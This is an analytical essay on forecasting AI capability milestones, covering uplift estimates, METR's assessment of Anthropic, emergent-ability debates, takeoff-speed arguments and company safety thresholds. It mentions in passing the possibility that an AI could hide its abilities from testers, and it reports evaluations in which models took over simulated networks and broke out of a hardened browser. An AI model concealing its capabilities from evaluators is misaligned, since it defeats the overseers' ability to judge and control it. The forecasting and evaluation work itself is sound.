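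Most of the uncertainty in the date now comes from the estimate of present uplift. Changing that estimate from 1.04 to 4 moves the date by more than two and a half years. When uplift is close to 1, a small error in it produces a large proportional error in the extra output, which is uplift minus one. For example, an uplift of 1.2 is only 0.16 higher than an uplift of 1.04, but it means five times as much extra output.

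### How much does AI speed up coding today?

The estimates in the last three rows come from real evidence. The lowest two are the ends of a range that METR found by measuring how much AI sped up software developers. Kokotajlo treats 1.04 as roughly a lower bound because METR thought its range was too low. METR (2026) explains that some developers expected so much help from AI that they avoided the study or left out the tasks where AI would help most. The study also paid $50 an hour, down from $150 in an earlier one, which may have put off others. These problems seem to have affected only a minority of developers and tasks, but METR was probably missing the heaviest users of AI, who most resemble staff at AI companies.

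The figure of 4 is the geometric mean of estimates from Anthropic's staff in April 2026. Taken literally, it means that Anthropic would be equally happy to keep its AI or to lose all of it and have its technical staff work four times as fast. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, which gives this interpretation, considers an effect that large very unlikely. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood privately estimated 1.7 for all AI research work, though the figure for coding alone would presumably be higher.

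METR (2026) had already criticized an earlier Anthropic staff survey for its small sample, coarse questions and framing, and concluded that it provided little information about the overall level of risk. Code output is also an unreliable measure. Anthropic's engineers contributed eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in an earlier period, but Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* acknowledges that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

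Staff surveys are more useful for estimating the growth rate. Anthropic's staff reported that uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, so the gain (uplift minus one) grew twelvefold, from 0.25 to 3. That is 3.6 doublings, or about one every two months. As with time horizons, this doubling time is still correct if staff misjudge the gain by the same factor each time, but not if their error grows. If the first figure was accurate and the second overstated the gain threefold, the gain grew only fourfold, and the true doubling time is 1.8 times as long as it appears.

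The doubling-time estimate also adjusts for Claude Mythos Preview, the system behind the second figure, because that system was more capable than Anthropic's long-run trend predicted. Treating it as if it had arrived when the trend would have produced it lengthens the doubling time to about 3.5 months. Kokotajlo chose 5 months, partly in deference to Lifland and Greenblatt, who had the impression that uplift was growing more slowly.

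That adjustment assumes the faster progress was temporary. If Mythos Preview was instead an early sign of a faster trend, the unadjusted two months would be the better estimate, and the formula would give April 2027. METR's later findings at Anthropic make a faster trend more plausible, but they don't make the staff's answers more reliable.

### When three methods agree

The third way to estimate the capability level needed for an Automated Coder uses revenue. AI companies' annualized revenue has grown about tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The authors guess how much the leading company would earn when it first had an Automated Coder, then extrapolate this relation to that revenue. Revenue is easy to measure, but it also depends on prices and on how much computing power a company uses to serve customers. Anthropic's revenue had grown tenfold a year for several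 years, and the authors expected that to slow to between fivefold and sevenfold.

Kokotajlo got similar dates from time horizons, uplift and revenue, which Lifland and colleagues found somewhat encouraging. The agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among three independent groups would be, because Kokotajlo chose the inputs for all three methods and already had a view about when the milestone would arrive. Lifland and colleagues acknowledge that they may have been subconsciously biased toward confirming their views, although they mostly avoided looking at the results while choosing inputs.

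The three authors' final forecasts in August, which combined the methods and added personal judgment, differed much more:

| Forecaster | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Brendan Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Eli Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

All three thought an early date possible, but their 90% dates span 40 years. Lifland moved the model's dates later to allow for unknown mistakes and a possible shortage of suitable training data. Halstead thought the model's 70% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 was too high and lowered it to 60%. All these dates assume that companies develop AI as fast as technically feasible.

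### METR's evidence from inside Anthropic

METR's assessment of Anthropic was unusual because outsiders rarely see how fast a company's unreleased systems are improving. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at the company from August 12 to October 29, 2026. They interviewed about 15 employees and examined data on test scores, computing power, hiring and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

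Most of the public evidence comes from the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch index. The best score rose by about 15 points a year before October 2025 and about 29 points a year afterward, according to figures from METR's chart reported in 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese news report. METR estimated that the later rate was 1.9 times the earlier one, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

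The interval covers only some of the uncertainty. Other reasonable ways of analyzing the scores gave ratios between 1.1 and 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the ratio fell to 1.4. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that other companies may tune their models more closely to benchmarks. Mowshowitz reports that adding Anthropic's recent internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9.

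METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change. It described its estimate that AI caused perhaps 80% of the current acceleration as a guess, and it thought other factors had probably contributed in late 2025. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, adds that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models. Most of the evidence also concerns tasks with clear answers.

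Anthropic redacted most of METR's key evidence, explaining that the details could help other AI developers. The redacted evidence could make a stronger case than the published scores, but METR reports that much of it had several plausible interpretations and that researchers at both organizations were unsure how to combine it. METR's judgment still deserves weight because METR saw the data and was not paid for the result.

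### From a faster pace to a superhuman researcher in 2027

METR measured an extra pace of 0.9 times the historical rate. Taking 80% of that gives a speedup of 1 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 1.72, close to the 1.7-fold speedup that Lifland and colleagues attributed to AI. The same calculation gives 2.6 if Anthropic is progressing at three times its historical rate, and only 1.24 at 1.3 times, the bottom of METR's range.

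According to Mowshowitz, Greenblatt had expected a speedup of 1.15 to 1.3 during the year, so 1.24 would have been no surprise. But a person who fully trusted Kokotajlo's model, which had given less than a 4% chance to 1.7 or more, should have doubted METR's estimate instead of accepting it. Suppose the estimate was five times as likely to appear if the true speedup was at least 1.7 as it was otherwise. By Bayes' rule, the probability would rise from 4% to

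(0.04 × 5) / (0.04 × 5 + 0.96) = 17%

The authors moved much further than this, which suggests they had little confidence in the model's 4%. They looked for reasons the model had been wrong but reached no strong conclusions. Some of the evidence was also available earlier. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic had already estimated a speedup of at least 1.5 in a document released with Claude Opus 5.5, about six weeks before METR's report.

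Speeding up overall progress 1.7-fold also takes much more than making every employee 1.7 times as productive, because research requires computing power for experiments as well as labor. If multiplying labor by *x* speeds progress by only the square root of *x*, a 1.7-fold speedup takes 2.9 times as much labor. On the same assumption, the fourfold uplift that staff reported in April would have doubled the pace of progress. But in one of its November calculations, the group put the speedup in May at only 1.2-fold. The delay between doing research and training a better model may explain some of the difference, but the difference is another reason to distrust the survey.

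The group's median of February 2027 for the Superhuman AI Researcher came from keeping only the simulated futures that matched METR's estimate, and those futures were unusual. Few simulations had reached a 1.7-fold speedup by November, and in many of those that did, AI was improving extremely fast. In the median case, AI in September 2026 already matched a typical human researcher's judgment about what to study. When the group also required a speedup of 1.2 in May, the dates became later, because the speedup grew less steeply in the remaining futures. The February date therefore depends on how fast the speedup is assumed to grow as well as on its present size.

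The forecast of 2027 is based on both this result and the simpler extrapolations. Cotra, who works at METR but did not see the unredacted report, observed that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year.

Others accepted METR's estimate but changed their forecasts less. In *Quickly, There’s No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) put the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%, but would be surprised, though not shocked, if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028 without a slowdown. Small differences in the rate of acceleration lead to large differences in the forecast date, and the measurements are noisy.

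Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, distinguishes the date at which AI fully automates AI research from what happens afterward. The report gives strong evidence that automation will come sooner, because AI is already helping more and improving faster, but only moderate evidence that progress will keep accelerating after that. With a fixed supply of computing power, progress would keep accelerating only if better AI provided more research labor, that labor increased total research effort, and that effort produced still better AI.

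Davidson thinks the first link is much stronger than it had seemed. The second is the most doubtful. Anthropic sped up without faster growth in training compute, which counts against the view that extra labor is nearly useless without such growth. But a cap on progress at several times today's pace would not have shown up yet. Some algorithms might also emerge only at larger training scales. METR saw no sign that a serious bottleneck would arise in the next 12 months, but it was not confident, and Anthropic redacted its analysis of several possible bottlenecks.

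This distinction affects how far a forecaster can safely extrapolate. To set a date for the Superhuman AI Researcher, a forecaster has to assume that the present speedup will continue for perhaps a year. To set one for superintelligence, the forecaster also has to assume that the feedback will stay strong after AI has replaced the researchers, and nobody has data on that situation.

### Do benchmark gains predict automation?

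Epoch AI found that three capability metrics had accelerated. It fitted several curves to past scores and checked which best predicted results it had held back. A test like this can make a forecast's growth rate more accurate, but it can't show whether the metric's growth will carry over to the work a milestone requires.

In *What AI can currently do is not the story* (2025), Ege Erdil, a former Epoch AI researcher, thinks that a trend often can't be turned into a date. Erdil accepts extrapolation for tasks that AI can already do at some minimal level, but not for tasks that it can't do at all. Most critics of benchmark forecasts expect automation to arrive later than the trend implies. Erdil expects it to arrive sooner, because forecasters who start from present abilities overlook the new ones that will appear.

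History supports this to some extent. In 2013, Frey and Osborne assumed that computers could do only what a programmer could specify in explicit rules, and machine learning soon proved them wrong. In 2016, the computer scientist Andrew Ng made a table of what AI could and couldn't do that did not include programming, mathematics or answering questions. Trends in the abilities he listed would not have given a date for any of these.

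Erdil makes the same objection to a 2024 economic forecast by Daron Acemoglu, who estimated that AI would raise output by about 0.7% over ten years. The calculation starts with the roughly 20% of work that language models could affect and assumes that companies would find 23% of that worth automating, or 4.6% of all work. Cutting costs by 15% on those tasks raises their productivity by about 17.6%, and 4.6% of 17.6% is 0.8%, close to Acemoglu's figure. The calculation is reasonable for a better version of the AI of 2024, but it assumes that the list of tasks AI can affect stays the same for a decade.

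Erdil would use the human brain to estimate the difficulty of tasks that AI can't yet do. Companies already have roughly enough computing power to match the brain's operation and its lifetime of learning, but they lack an equally good learning algorithm. Evolution produced one, and physical limits imply that this took fewer than 10⁴⁵ operations. People have so far used between 10²⁶ and 10³⁰ in their own search. Erdil treats each tenfold increase from there to 10⁴⁵ as equally likely to be the one that yields the algorithm. If total computation grows a thousandfold by 2030, it will cover three of the remaining 15 to 19 tenfold increases, so the chance of finding the algorithm by then is 16% to 20%. Halving this to allow for errors in the model gives about 10%.

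Erdil expects the true probability to be significantly higher, because companies can make up for a worse algorithm with more computing power. Even so, the argument is more convincing as a warning about extrapolation than as a replacement for it, because the forecast it gives is very loose. The method includes no measurement that could show within a year that the estimate was wrong, and the range of 15 to 19 orders of magnitude is so wide that the estimate depends heavily on opinion.

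The warning applies only partly to the Automated Coder, since AI can already do much of the coding. It is more serious for the Superhuman AI Researcher, which must also choose promising questions and judge results. Erdil's argument implies that these abilities could appear abruptly, even though none of the evaluations AIs designed for METR were useful. But a forecaster who expects them in 2027 because coding has improved is assuming a link between coding and these abilities that nobody has measured well.

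Benchmarks and uplift can diverge widely, as they did in the AI Futures Project's own tracking. Earlier in 2026, the group judged that events were moving at about 65% of the pace in *AI 2027*. The blog Second Thoughts pointed out that this average came mainly from measures such as benchmark scores and data center construction, while uplift was at only 17% of its predicted level. The AI Futures Project replied that the comparison was arguably too harsh, because the scenario had started from an estimate of uplift in early 2025 that later proved too high. It also said that its estimates of uplift remained very uncertain. By November, the group estimated that the speedup from AI was five months ahead of the scenario. A real acceleration explains some of that reversal, but such a large change within a year probably also means that uplift is poorly measured.

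Two systems that were nearly tied on Epoch AI's index scored differently on its November 2026 test of real work, which Hong described. Measured against the standard Epoch expects of its employees, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82%. In research tasks, the systems tended to reuse existing ideas, settle for their first attempt and miss the most important findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people. These are weaknesses in judgment, the ability a Superhuman AI Researcher would need most.

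A gap of 17 points is hard to reconcile with the idea that a given index score always represents the same usefulness, though one organization's tasks are a narrow sample and human grading adds some noise. The gap also fits one of METR's explanations for the lower ratio across all developers, which is that Anthropic's models are less tuned to benchmarks than others. A forecast that assigns automated research to a fixed index score would treat both systems as equally far from it, even though Claude Fable 5.2 was considerably closer on Epoch's own work.

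## Can a dangerous capability arrive suddenly while a metric rises smoothly?

When a task has many steps, an AI's success rate on the whole task can rise suddenly while its reliability on each step rises smoothly. If an AI completes each step with probability *p*, and one failed step ends the attempt, it completes a task of *n* steps with probability *p*ⁿ. For 20 steps, reliabilities of 90%, 95% and 99% per step give success rates of 12%, 36% and 82%. Someone tracking only single steps would see a gain of nine percentage points and could miss that success on the whole task had gone from rare to usual.

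| Reliability per step | 5 steps | 20 steps | 100 steps | Length completed half the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 59% | 12% | 0.003% | 7 steps |
| 95% | 77% | 36% | 0.6% | 14 steps |
| 99% | 95% | 82% | 37% | 69 steps |
| 99.9% | 99.5% | 98% | 90% | 693 steps |

The last column comes from setting *p*ⁿ to 0.5, which gives *n* = ln 0.5 / ln *p*. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) uses this formula to argue that small gains on short tests can become large gains on long tasks. Once *p* is close to 1, halving the error rate roughly doubles the length of task an AI can manage. Time horizons could therefore keep doubling while accuracy on single steps improves by less and less.

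The success rate on a given task rises steeply but not instantly. If the 50% horizon doubles every 131 days, the rate goes from 1% to 10% in 131 days under this model. It reaches 50% about seven and a half months later and 90% about a year after that. A developer that ran the task every few months would have warning of the change.

### Where the simple formula fails

The steps of a real task vary in reliability and depend on one another. Sinha and colleagues gave language models a list of words with a number for each, then named one word per turn and asked for a running total of the numbers. The task required no planning or outside knowledge, and most of the models got the first step right almost every time. But even the best, Qwen3-32B, fell below 50% accuracy within 15 turns when it had to answer immediately. Accuracy on individual turns fell as the task went on, partly because models made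 more mistakes after seeing their own earlier ones.

Larger models had the same problem, but models that reason before answering did not. Without written reasoning, DeepSeek-V3 could not complete four steps in one turn, while its reasoning version, R1, could complete more than 100. A new training method can therefore produce a much larger jump than the formula would predict from gradual improvement.

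Steps can also become harder because they belong to a longer task. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) found in four experiments on two open models that asking for twice as many steps lowered accuracy on the first steps, which were the same in both versions. In that case, multiplying success rates from short tasks would overestimate success on long ones.

Differences between tasks have the opposite effect. Suppose an AI is 99.9% reliable per step on half of all 20-step tasks and 80% reliable on the rest. Its average reliability is about 90%, but it completes 50% of the tasks, rather than the 12% it would complete if it were 90% reliable on all of them, because it nearly always finishes the easy ones.

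Such differences make it hard to infer from time horizons alone how failures occur. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), Ord proposed that each minute of a task, measured in human working time, carries the same risk of failure. The 80% horizon would then be about a third of the 50% horizon, but METR's data give ratios of a fifth or less. Ord later concluded that the risk falls as a task goes on. Zhao shows that a mixture of easy and hard tasks, each with a constant risk, could produce the same success curve.

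### The debate over "emergent abilities"

AI researchers argued about sudden jumps before METR published any time horizons. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) defined an ability as emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones do not, so nobody could predict it by extrapolating from the smaller models. On a test of simple arithmetic, for example, versions of GPT-3 scored close to zero until the score jumped at 13 billion parameters.

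Their paper also describes a mistaken explanation for a model's failure. Even the largest GPT-3 model did no better than chance on Word in Context, a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3's developers suggested that its design or training objective might be the cause. Google's PaLM later passed the test without a major change of design, mostly because it was larger.

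Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that the jumps came from the way the tests were scored. If a five-digit answer counts only when every digit is right, its success rate is roughly the fifth power of the success rate per digit. When Schaeffer and colleagues counted wrong digits instead, GPT-3's arithmetic improved smoothly with model size. They also found that more than 92% of the emergent abilities claimed on BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, appeared under two all-or-nothing scoring rules.

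Small test sets made the problem worse because a model with a low success rate can score zero on them. A model that gets each digit right 40% of the time gets a five-digit answer right 1% of the time, so it has more than a one-in-three chance of scoring zero on a test of 100 questions. When Schaeffer and colleagues used more questions, they found that even the smallest GPT-3 models did better than chance.

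Stanford HAI, the university's AI institute, described the work under the heading "Artificial General Intelligence Will Be Foreseeable", which goes well beyond the evidence. Schaeffer and colleagues knew which abilities had appeared and could look for a smooth measure of each, while a forecaster must choose the measure beforehand and know which value of it will matter. Wei and colleagues had already noticed that loss improved on six of their tasks while accuracy stayed near chance, but this did not let them predict when accuracy would rise.

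Later results support both sides. *Multi-Step Reasoning in Korean and the Emergent Mirage* (2025) tested 19 models on multi-step problems and found that scores stayed near zero and then rose suddenly. A regression fitted to the weaker models correctly predicted the stronger models' accuracy at every intermediate step and failed only at the last step, which was simple division in one set of problems. The paper attributes the jump to errors accumulating across steps, much as Schaeffer and colleagues would expect.

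However, *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) found that performance on MMLU and a similar test, C-Eval, began to improve only once pretraining loss fell below a certain level. This remained true when the researchers replaced accuracy with a continuous measure, either the probability of the correct answer or the Brier score.

Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, found sudden changes during training. They studied small models of five sizes, with ten training runs per size from different random starting values. On a task of continuing a repeated sequence, the probability of the correct next token stayed very low and then jumped between two saved versions of the model. The timing varied randomly between runs, though larger models learned the task earlier on average.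 The jump coincided with the model learning which earlier tokens to attend to, and copying those attention patterns into the version saved just before the jump recovered most of the ability.

A leap during training need not produce a leap between finished systems. In a reply quoted in *Quick Nate/Eliezer comments on discontinuity*, Katja Grace says that a leap during training matters only if it makes a new system discontinuously better than the previous one. The models in the 2026 experiments were also tiny, with at most 410 million parameters, and the tasks were simple. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on models' internal workings, nevertheless concludes that such transitions undermine forecasts of what a model will develop. This conclusion is most convincing for single skills. A broad average can rise smoothly because a model acquires many skills at different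 times, but a task that requires all of them becomes possible only when the model acquires the last one.

### When the harm is all-or-nothing

Giving partial credit works well for studying arithmetic but can be a bad way to measure danger. A nearly complete virus can't infect anyone, so an all-or-nothing score may be the right way to measure whether AI can help reconstruct a pathogen. Even if the ability improved smoothly under another score, the effects of the first success would be just as sudden.

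The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), for example, measured progress on cyberattacks with a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take human experts about 20 hours. The average number of steps that models completed with a budget of 10 million tokens rose from 1.7 for GPT-4o, released in August 2024, to 9.8 for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. No run completed more than 22 steps.

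The Decoder reports averages of 16 steps for Opus 4.6, evidently with a larger budget, and 22 for Claude Mythos Preview. The average rose by less than 40%, but complete takeovers of the network went from none to three in ten attempts. AISI reports that a later version of Mythos Preview succeeded in six of ten attempts, and in three of ten on a second simulated attack that no model had completed before. Testing only newly released models would have missed the later version's improvement.

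If attackers can retry, an AI system becomes dangerous earlier, at a lower success rate. An attacker with a 12% chance of success per attempt has a 92% chance of succeeding at least once in 20 independent attempts. If a failed attempt alerts the victim, the attacker may need a much more reliable system. A cyberattack can also do harm when it only partly succeeds, since an intruder may steal data without controlling the whole network.

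### Christiano and Yudkowsky on sudden progress

Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky disagree about whether AI's largest effects will follow this pattern. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* summarizes their dispute, which also led to their olympiad forecasts. World output now doubles about every 25 years. Christiano expects it to double within some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. His main reason is that before anyone can build a powerful technology, someone can usually build a slightly worse version that is still very useful. He still gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance.

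Yudkowsky argues that smooth changes in a technology can have abrupt effects, as in a nuclear chain reaction. If each neutron produces 0.999 new ones on average, a population of a million falls to about 45 after 10,000 generations. At 1.001, it grows to about 22 billion. Yudkowsky thinks AI that improves itself could cross a similar threshold. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* questions the analogy, because AI research has no clear equivalent of neutrons being lost. Even a modest AI could keep making improvements, and what matters is whether each one makes the next easier or harder.

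Yudkowsky's other main example is evolution. The number of neurons roughly quadrupled from monkeys to chimpanzees and again from chimpanzees to humans, but only the second increase led to science and nuclear weapons. Christiano replies that evolution was not selecting for science, whereas companies will be trying to make AI useful and will soon find easy improvements. This weakens the analogy considerably, though companies can still overlook an idea.

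Their dispute also bears on trend metrics. Matthew Barnett pointed out that the GPT models had stayed roughly on trend in perplexity. The writer Gwern answered that people couldn't tell from a particular perplexity value that a model would become useful at that level. Yudkowsky agreed, adding that a smooth trend is little help unless people know where on it capabilities will jump. Christiano offered to forecast revenue, jobs or any benchmark instead, and challenged Yudkowsky to name something better. Christiano's reply is fair for effects that people can measure in advance, but it doesn't help with a harm whose first occurrence would be a catastrophe. Perplexity isn't always smooth either, as the 2026 break in OpenAI's pretraining loss showed.

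If Christiano is right, forecasters can rely on both trend metrics and milestones. Revenue and uplift should rise visibly for years, and moderate milestones, such as AI doubling the speed of research, should come well before extreme ones. If Yudkowsky is right, they can rely on neither, because regulation could keep useful AI from affecting the economy and an AI could hide its abilities from its testers. The last milestone might come too late for anyone to act on it, so safety measures would have to be ready beforehand.

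Recent evidence fits Christiano's account somewhat better. Christiano predicted that AI that is mediocre at improving AI would come before AI that is great at it. Yudkowsky agreed but suggested the gap might be a month or even an hour, and AI has already been speeding up research for longer than that. But both expected steady growth before any sudden change, so steady growth alone does little to show who is right. The olympiad result, which Yudkowsky had thought likelier than Christiano did, slightly favors Yudkowsky's account, but it concerned the pace of progress in one field, not whether progress would be abrupt.

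### How researchers' effort smooths a benchmark

Benchmark trends may be smooth partly because of how researchers work. Ryan Greenblatt argues this in *Researcher incentives cause smoother progress on benchmarks*, using ImageNet, a test of image recognition. Batch normalization, a technique for training neural networks, was a relatively large advance, and removing it would greatly harm later systems. Yet the paper that introduced it lowered the best error rate only from 4.94% to 4.82%. Greenblatt suspects the researchers stopped improving their system once they had beaten the record. Later researchers could then achieve the rest of the gain in small steps.

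The example is not conclusive, because ImageNet contains labeling errors and an error rate below 5% leaves little room for improvement. Some commenters also expected that, as AGI approached, developers would compete just as hard for small gains, which would make progress toward AGI smooth too.

If Greenblatt is right, progress should be less smooth on tests that few people compete over. Christiano similarly argues that AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, succeeded suddenly because too few people had been working on the problem to fill in the intermediate steps. Many dangerous abilities may be neglected in the same way, because companies have little reason to compete publicly on, for example, helping someone make a pathogen. A general improvement in AI could then cause a large jump in scores that had barely changed for years. Forecasters could check this by comparing how far results scatter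 around the trend on popular and neglected benchmarks.

### Predicting the steep part from component skills

A forecaster can anticipate some jumps by testing each step of a task separately before any AI can complete the whole task. Each test starts with the earlier steps already done correctly, because otherwise an AI that always fails at step 3 would never reach step 4.

Measuring the reliability of each step shows which improvement to watch for, but an average over the steps can hide it. Suppose an AI completes 19 of 20 steps with 99% reliability and the other with 10%. The average reliability is about 95%. If every step were that reliable, the AI would complete the whole task 33% of the time, but its true success rate is 8%. If a new system raises the weak step to 90%, the success rate jumps to 74%.

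AISI's network attack gives a rough test of the simpler method. If all steps were equally reliable and the first failure ended the attempt, the average number completed would be

*p*(1 − *p*ⁿ) / (1 − *p*)

Averages of 16 and 22 steps out of 32 then imply per-step success rates of about 95.3% and 97.6%, which would mean that 22% and 46% of attempts succeed completely. The actual rates were zero for Claude Opus 4.6 and 30% for Mythos Preview. The calculation would have indicated that complete attacks were close, but it overestimated the success rates, perhaps because some later steps are harder. With only ten attempts, though, three successes are still compatible with a true rate of 46%.

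A forecaster can check whether steps become harder in longer tasks by repeating Zhao's comparison, giving an AI the same opening steps in a short task and a long one. Running each task many times also helps, because ten attempts would probably miss a rise in the success rate from 0.1% to 1%, even though success may become common only months later.

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) presents a related method for failures that are rare in each use but likely across billions of uses. The method estimates how likely individual queries are to produce a dangerous response, then extrapolates how the highest of those probabilities will grow with the number of queries. The forecasts worked for up to a thousand times as many queries as the study had tested. They apply to wider use of an existing model and do not predict what a better model will be able to do.

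Forecasters cannot use component tests to predict when a capability will arrive while every system fails at an essential step, as every system did when METR asked for useful evaluation designs. The calculated success rate for the whole task is then zero, however well systems do on the other steps. Forecasters can still test the failed step often, because the whole task may become feasible soon after a system first succeeds at it.

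## Which measures do companies and governments use to decide when to act?

AI companies mostly use milestones to decide when a model needs stronger safeguards. Their safety frameworks describe dangerous abilities in words, and the companies use test scores mainly as evidence that a model may have one. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the governance research institute GovAI, notes that these frameworks helped shape California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act. In November 2026, OpenAI proposed adding a shared limit on a continuous measure, how well a model predicts text.

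### Thresholds written in words

The table gives one threshold each from OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) and the September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*. A zero-day exploit is an attack that uses a flaw the software's makers don't know about.

| Company | Threshold | Who decides | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
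| OpenAI | Cybersecurity, Critical level: the model develops "functional zero-day exploits of all severity levels" in many well-protected critical systems without human help | OpenAI's leadership, advised by its Safety Advisory Group | Automated tests, then studies by experts |
| Anthropic | AI research: models could "fully substitute for our entire set of Research Scientists and Research Engineers" at a competitive cost | The CEO and the Responsible Scaling Officer | A written Risk Report, sometimes with outside review |
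| Google DeepMind | AI research: the use of AI has made AI progress substantially faster than its historical rate | Google's internal governance councils | Early-warning tests |

OpenAI's framework has two levels, High and Critical. A model at the High level makes an existing danger significantly worse, and OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before releasing it. A model at the Critical level creates a new kind of danger and needs safeguards during development too. Until OpenAI has specified those safeguards, the framework requires it to "halt further development".

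All of these thresholds leave a lot to judgment. Under OpenAI's alternative condition, a model has Critical cyber ability if it can plan and carry out new attack strategies from a general goal, but experts could disagree about what counts as new. Anthropic writes that it can't yet say in much detail which evaluations will determine whether a model has crossed a threshold. According to *Anthropic Releases Responsible Scaling Policy v3.0 with New Safety Roadmap*, the company admitted in February 2026 that its thresholds had proved "far more ambiguous" than it expected.

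Anthropic has also become less definite about what it will do when a threshold is crossed. According to GovAI, the company's first policy, from 2023, committed it to pause if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before the next level. The current policy separates Anthropic's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic says it can't commit to following on its own. It argues that if careful companies stop while others continue, the least careful ones will set the pace. Anthropic still promises to delay development if it has a model that crosses the AI research threshold and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one.

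### How test scores feed into the decision

OpenAI gives its automated tests "indicative thresholds", scores chosen in advance as signs that a model may have reached a dangerous level of capability. It runs the tests on a version of the model that almost never refuses requests, with the best available tools, to approximate what a determined attacker could get out of it. A high score doesn't settle the question, because the Safety Advisory Group reviews the results and can decide that the model has reached the dangerous level, that it hasn't, or that it needs deeper study. OpenAI treats even a careful test as a lower bound on what the model can do, because people may later find better ways to use it.

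Google DeepMind sets alert thresholds below the capability levels it considers dangerous, so that it should get a warning before a later model reaches one. In 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro passed the alert threshold for cyberattacks but did not reach the dangerous level. Google said a new version might reach that level within months, and it sped up its work on safeguards.

How far below the dangerous level an alert should be depends on the trend. Suppose a metric doubles every *d* months, the company tests every *k* months and safeguards take *s* months to build. In the worst case, a model passes the alert just after a test, so the company loses *k* months before it notices. To finish in time for the dangerous value *c*, it needs an alert at or below

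*c* / 2^((*k* + *s*)/*d*)

A company that tests its models every three months and needs six months to build safeguards should set its alert at 41% of the dangerous value if the metric doubles every seven months. If the metric doubles every 3.6 months, the rate METR estimated for time horizons in November 2026, the alert should be at 18%, so an alert that was early enough in 2025 could be far too late now.

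Anthropic publishes its Risk Reports every three to six months. At the November rate, time horizons would grow 1.8-fold in three months and 3.2-fold in six. Anthropic's policy allows for this by requiring a separate analysis within 30 days of finding that an internal model poses much greater risks than earlier ones. Forecasts can also trigger action at OpenAI, whose framework calls for extreme caution with models "forecasted to reach" the Critical level.

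### Thresholds that contain a trend

Anthropic's AI research threshold has a second condition, the doubled rate of progress discussed earlier. The company measures the baseline rate over at least three generations of models. Anthropic need only "observe or expect" the doubling, so a forecast alone could cross the threshold. In Anthropic's example, effective compute normally grows by a factor of 9 a year, so a doubled rate would multiply it by 81, which is two years' progress in one.

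OpenAI's Critical threshold for self-improvement combines a milestone with a trend. The milestone, which OpenAI calls the leading indicator, is a superhuman research-scientist agent. The trend, the lagging indicator, is developing a new generation of model in a fifth of the time that similar progress took in 2024, and keeping up that pace for several months. OpenAI's example is an improvement as large as that from o1 to o3 in four weeks.

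These two trend conditions set very different thresholds. METR estimated that Anthropic was progressing at about twice its historical rate, which is near Anthropic's own threshold but far below OpenAI's fivefold one. Waiting for the fivefold rate to last is also risky. By the time a company could confirm that it had kept up that rate for three months, it would already have made 15 months of progress at the 2024 pace. The milestone could come earlier, but deciding whether an agent is a superhuman research scientist raises the same problems as resolving a question about the Superhuman AI Researcher.

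### OpenAI's first Critical model

OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced on August 7, after a few days of internal tests, that the company could not rule out Critical cyber ability in Astra, an unreleased model. On September 1 OpenAI concluded that Astra had crossed the Critical threshold.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) shows that a benchmark can be of little use when a model scores near the maximum. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that the model might have seen material about those flaws in training, so it built a new test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently, all in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. Astra did much better on this test than OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two previously unreported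 flaws.

Experts then gave Astra harder targets. It broke out of a hardened browser and ran commands on the computer running it. In a hardened operating system, it combined several flaws to go from an ordinary account to full control. These results come close to demonstrating the milestone directly, though the threshold refers to "many" critical systems and OpenAI, which chose the cautious reading, described successes against only a few.

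The threshold was less useful as a guide to what to do next. In April 2025, the critique *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* objected that OpenAI hadn't specified how it would respond to Critical models. OpenAI said in the framework that it expected to update the document before any model reached that level. Yet on August 18, 11 days after the first warning about Astra, OpenAI was still rewriting it, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). The rule to halt development also ends when OpenAI itself judges its safeguards adequate.

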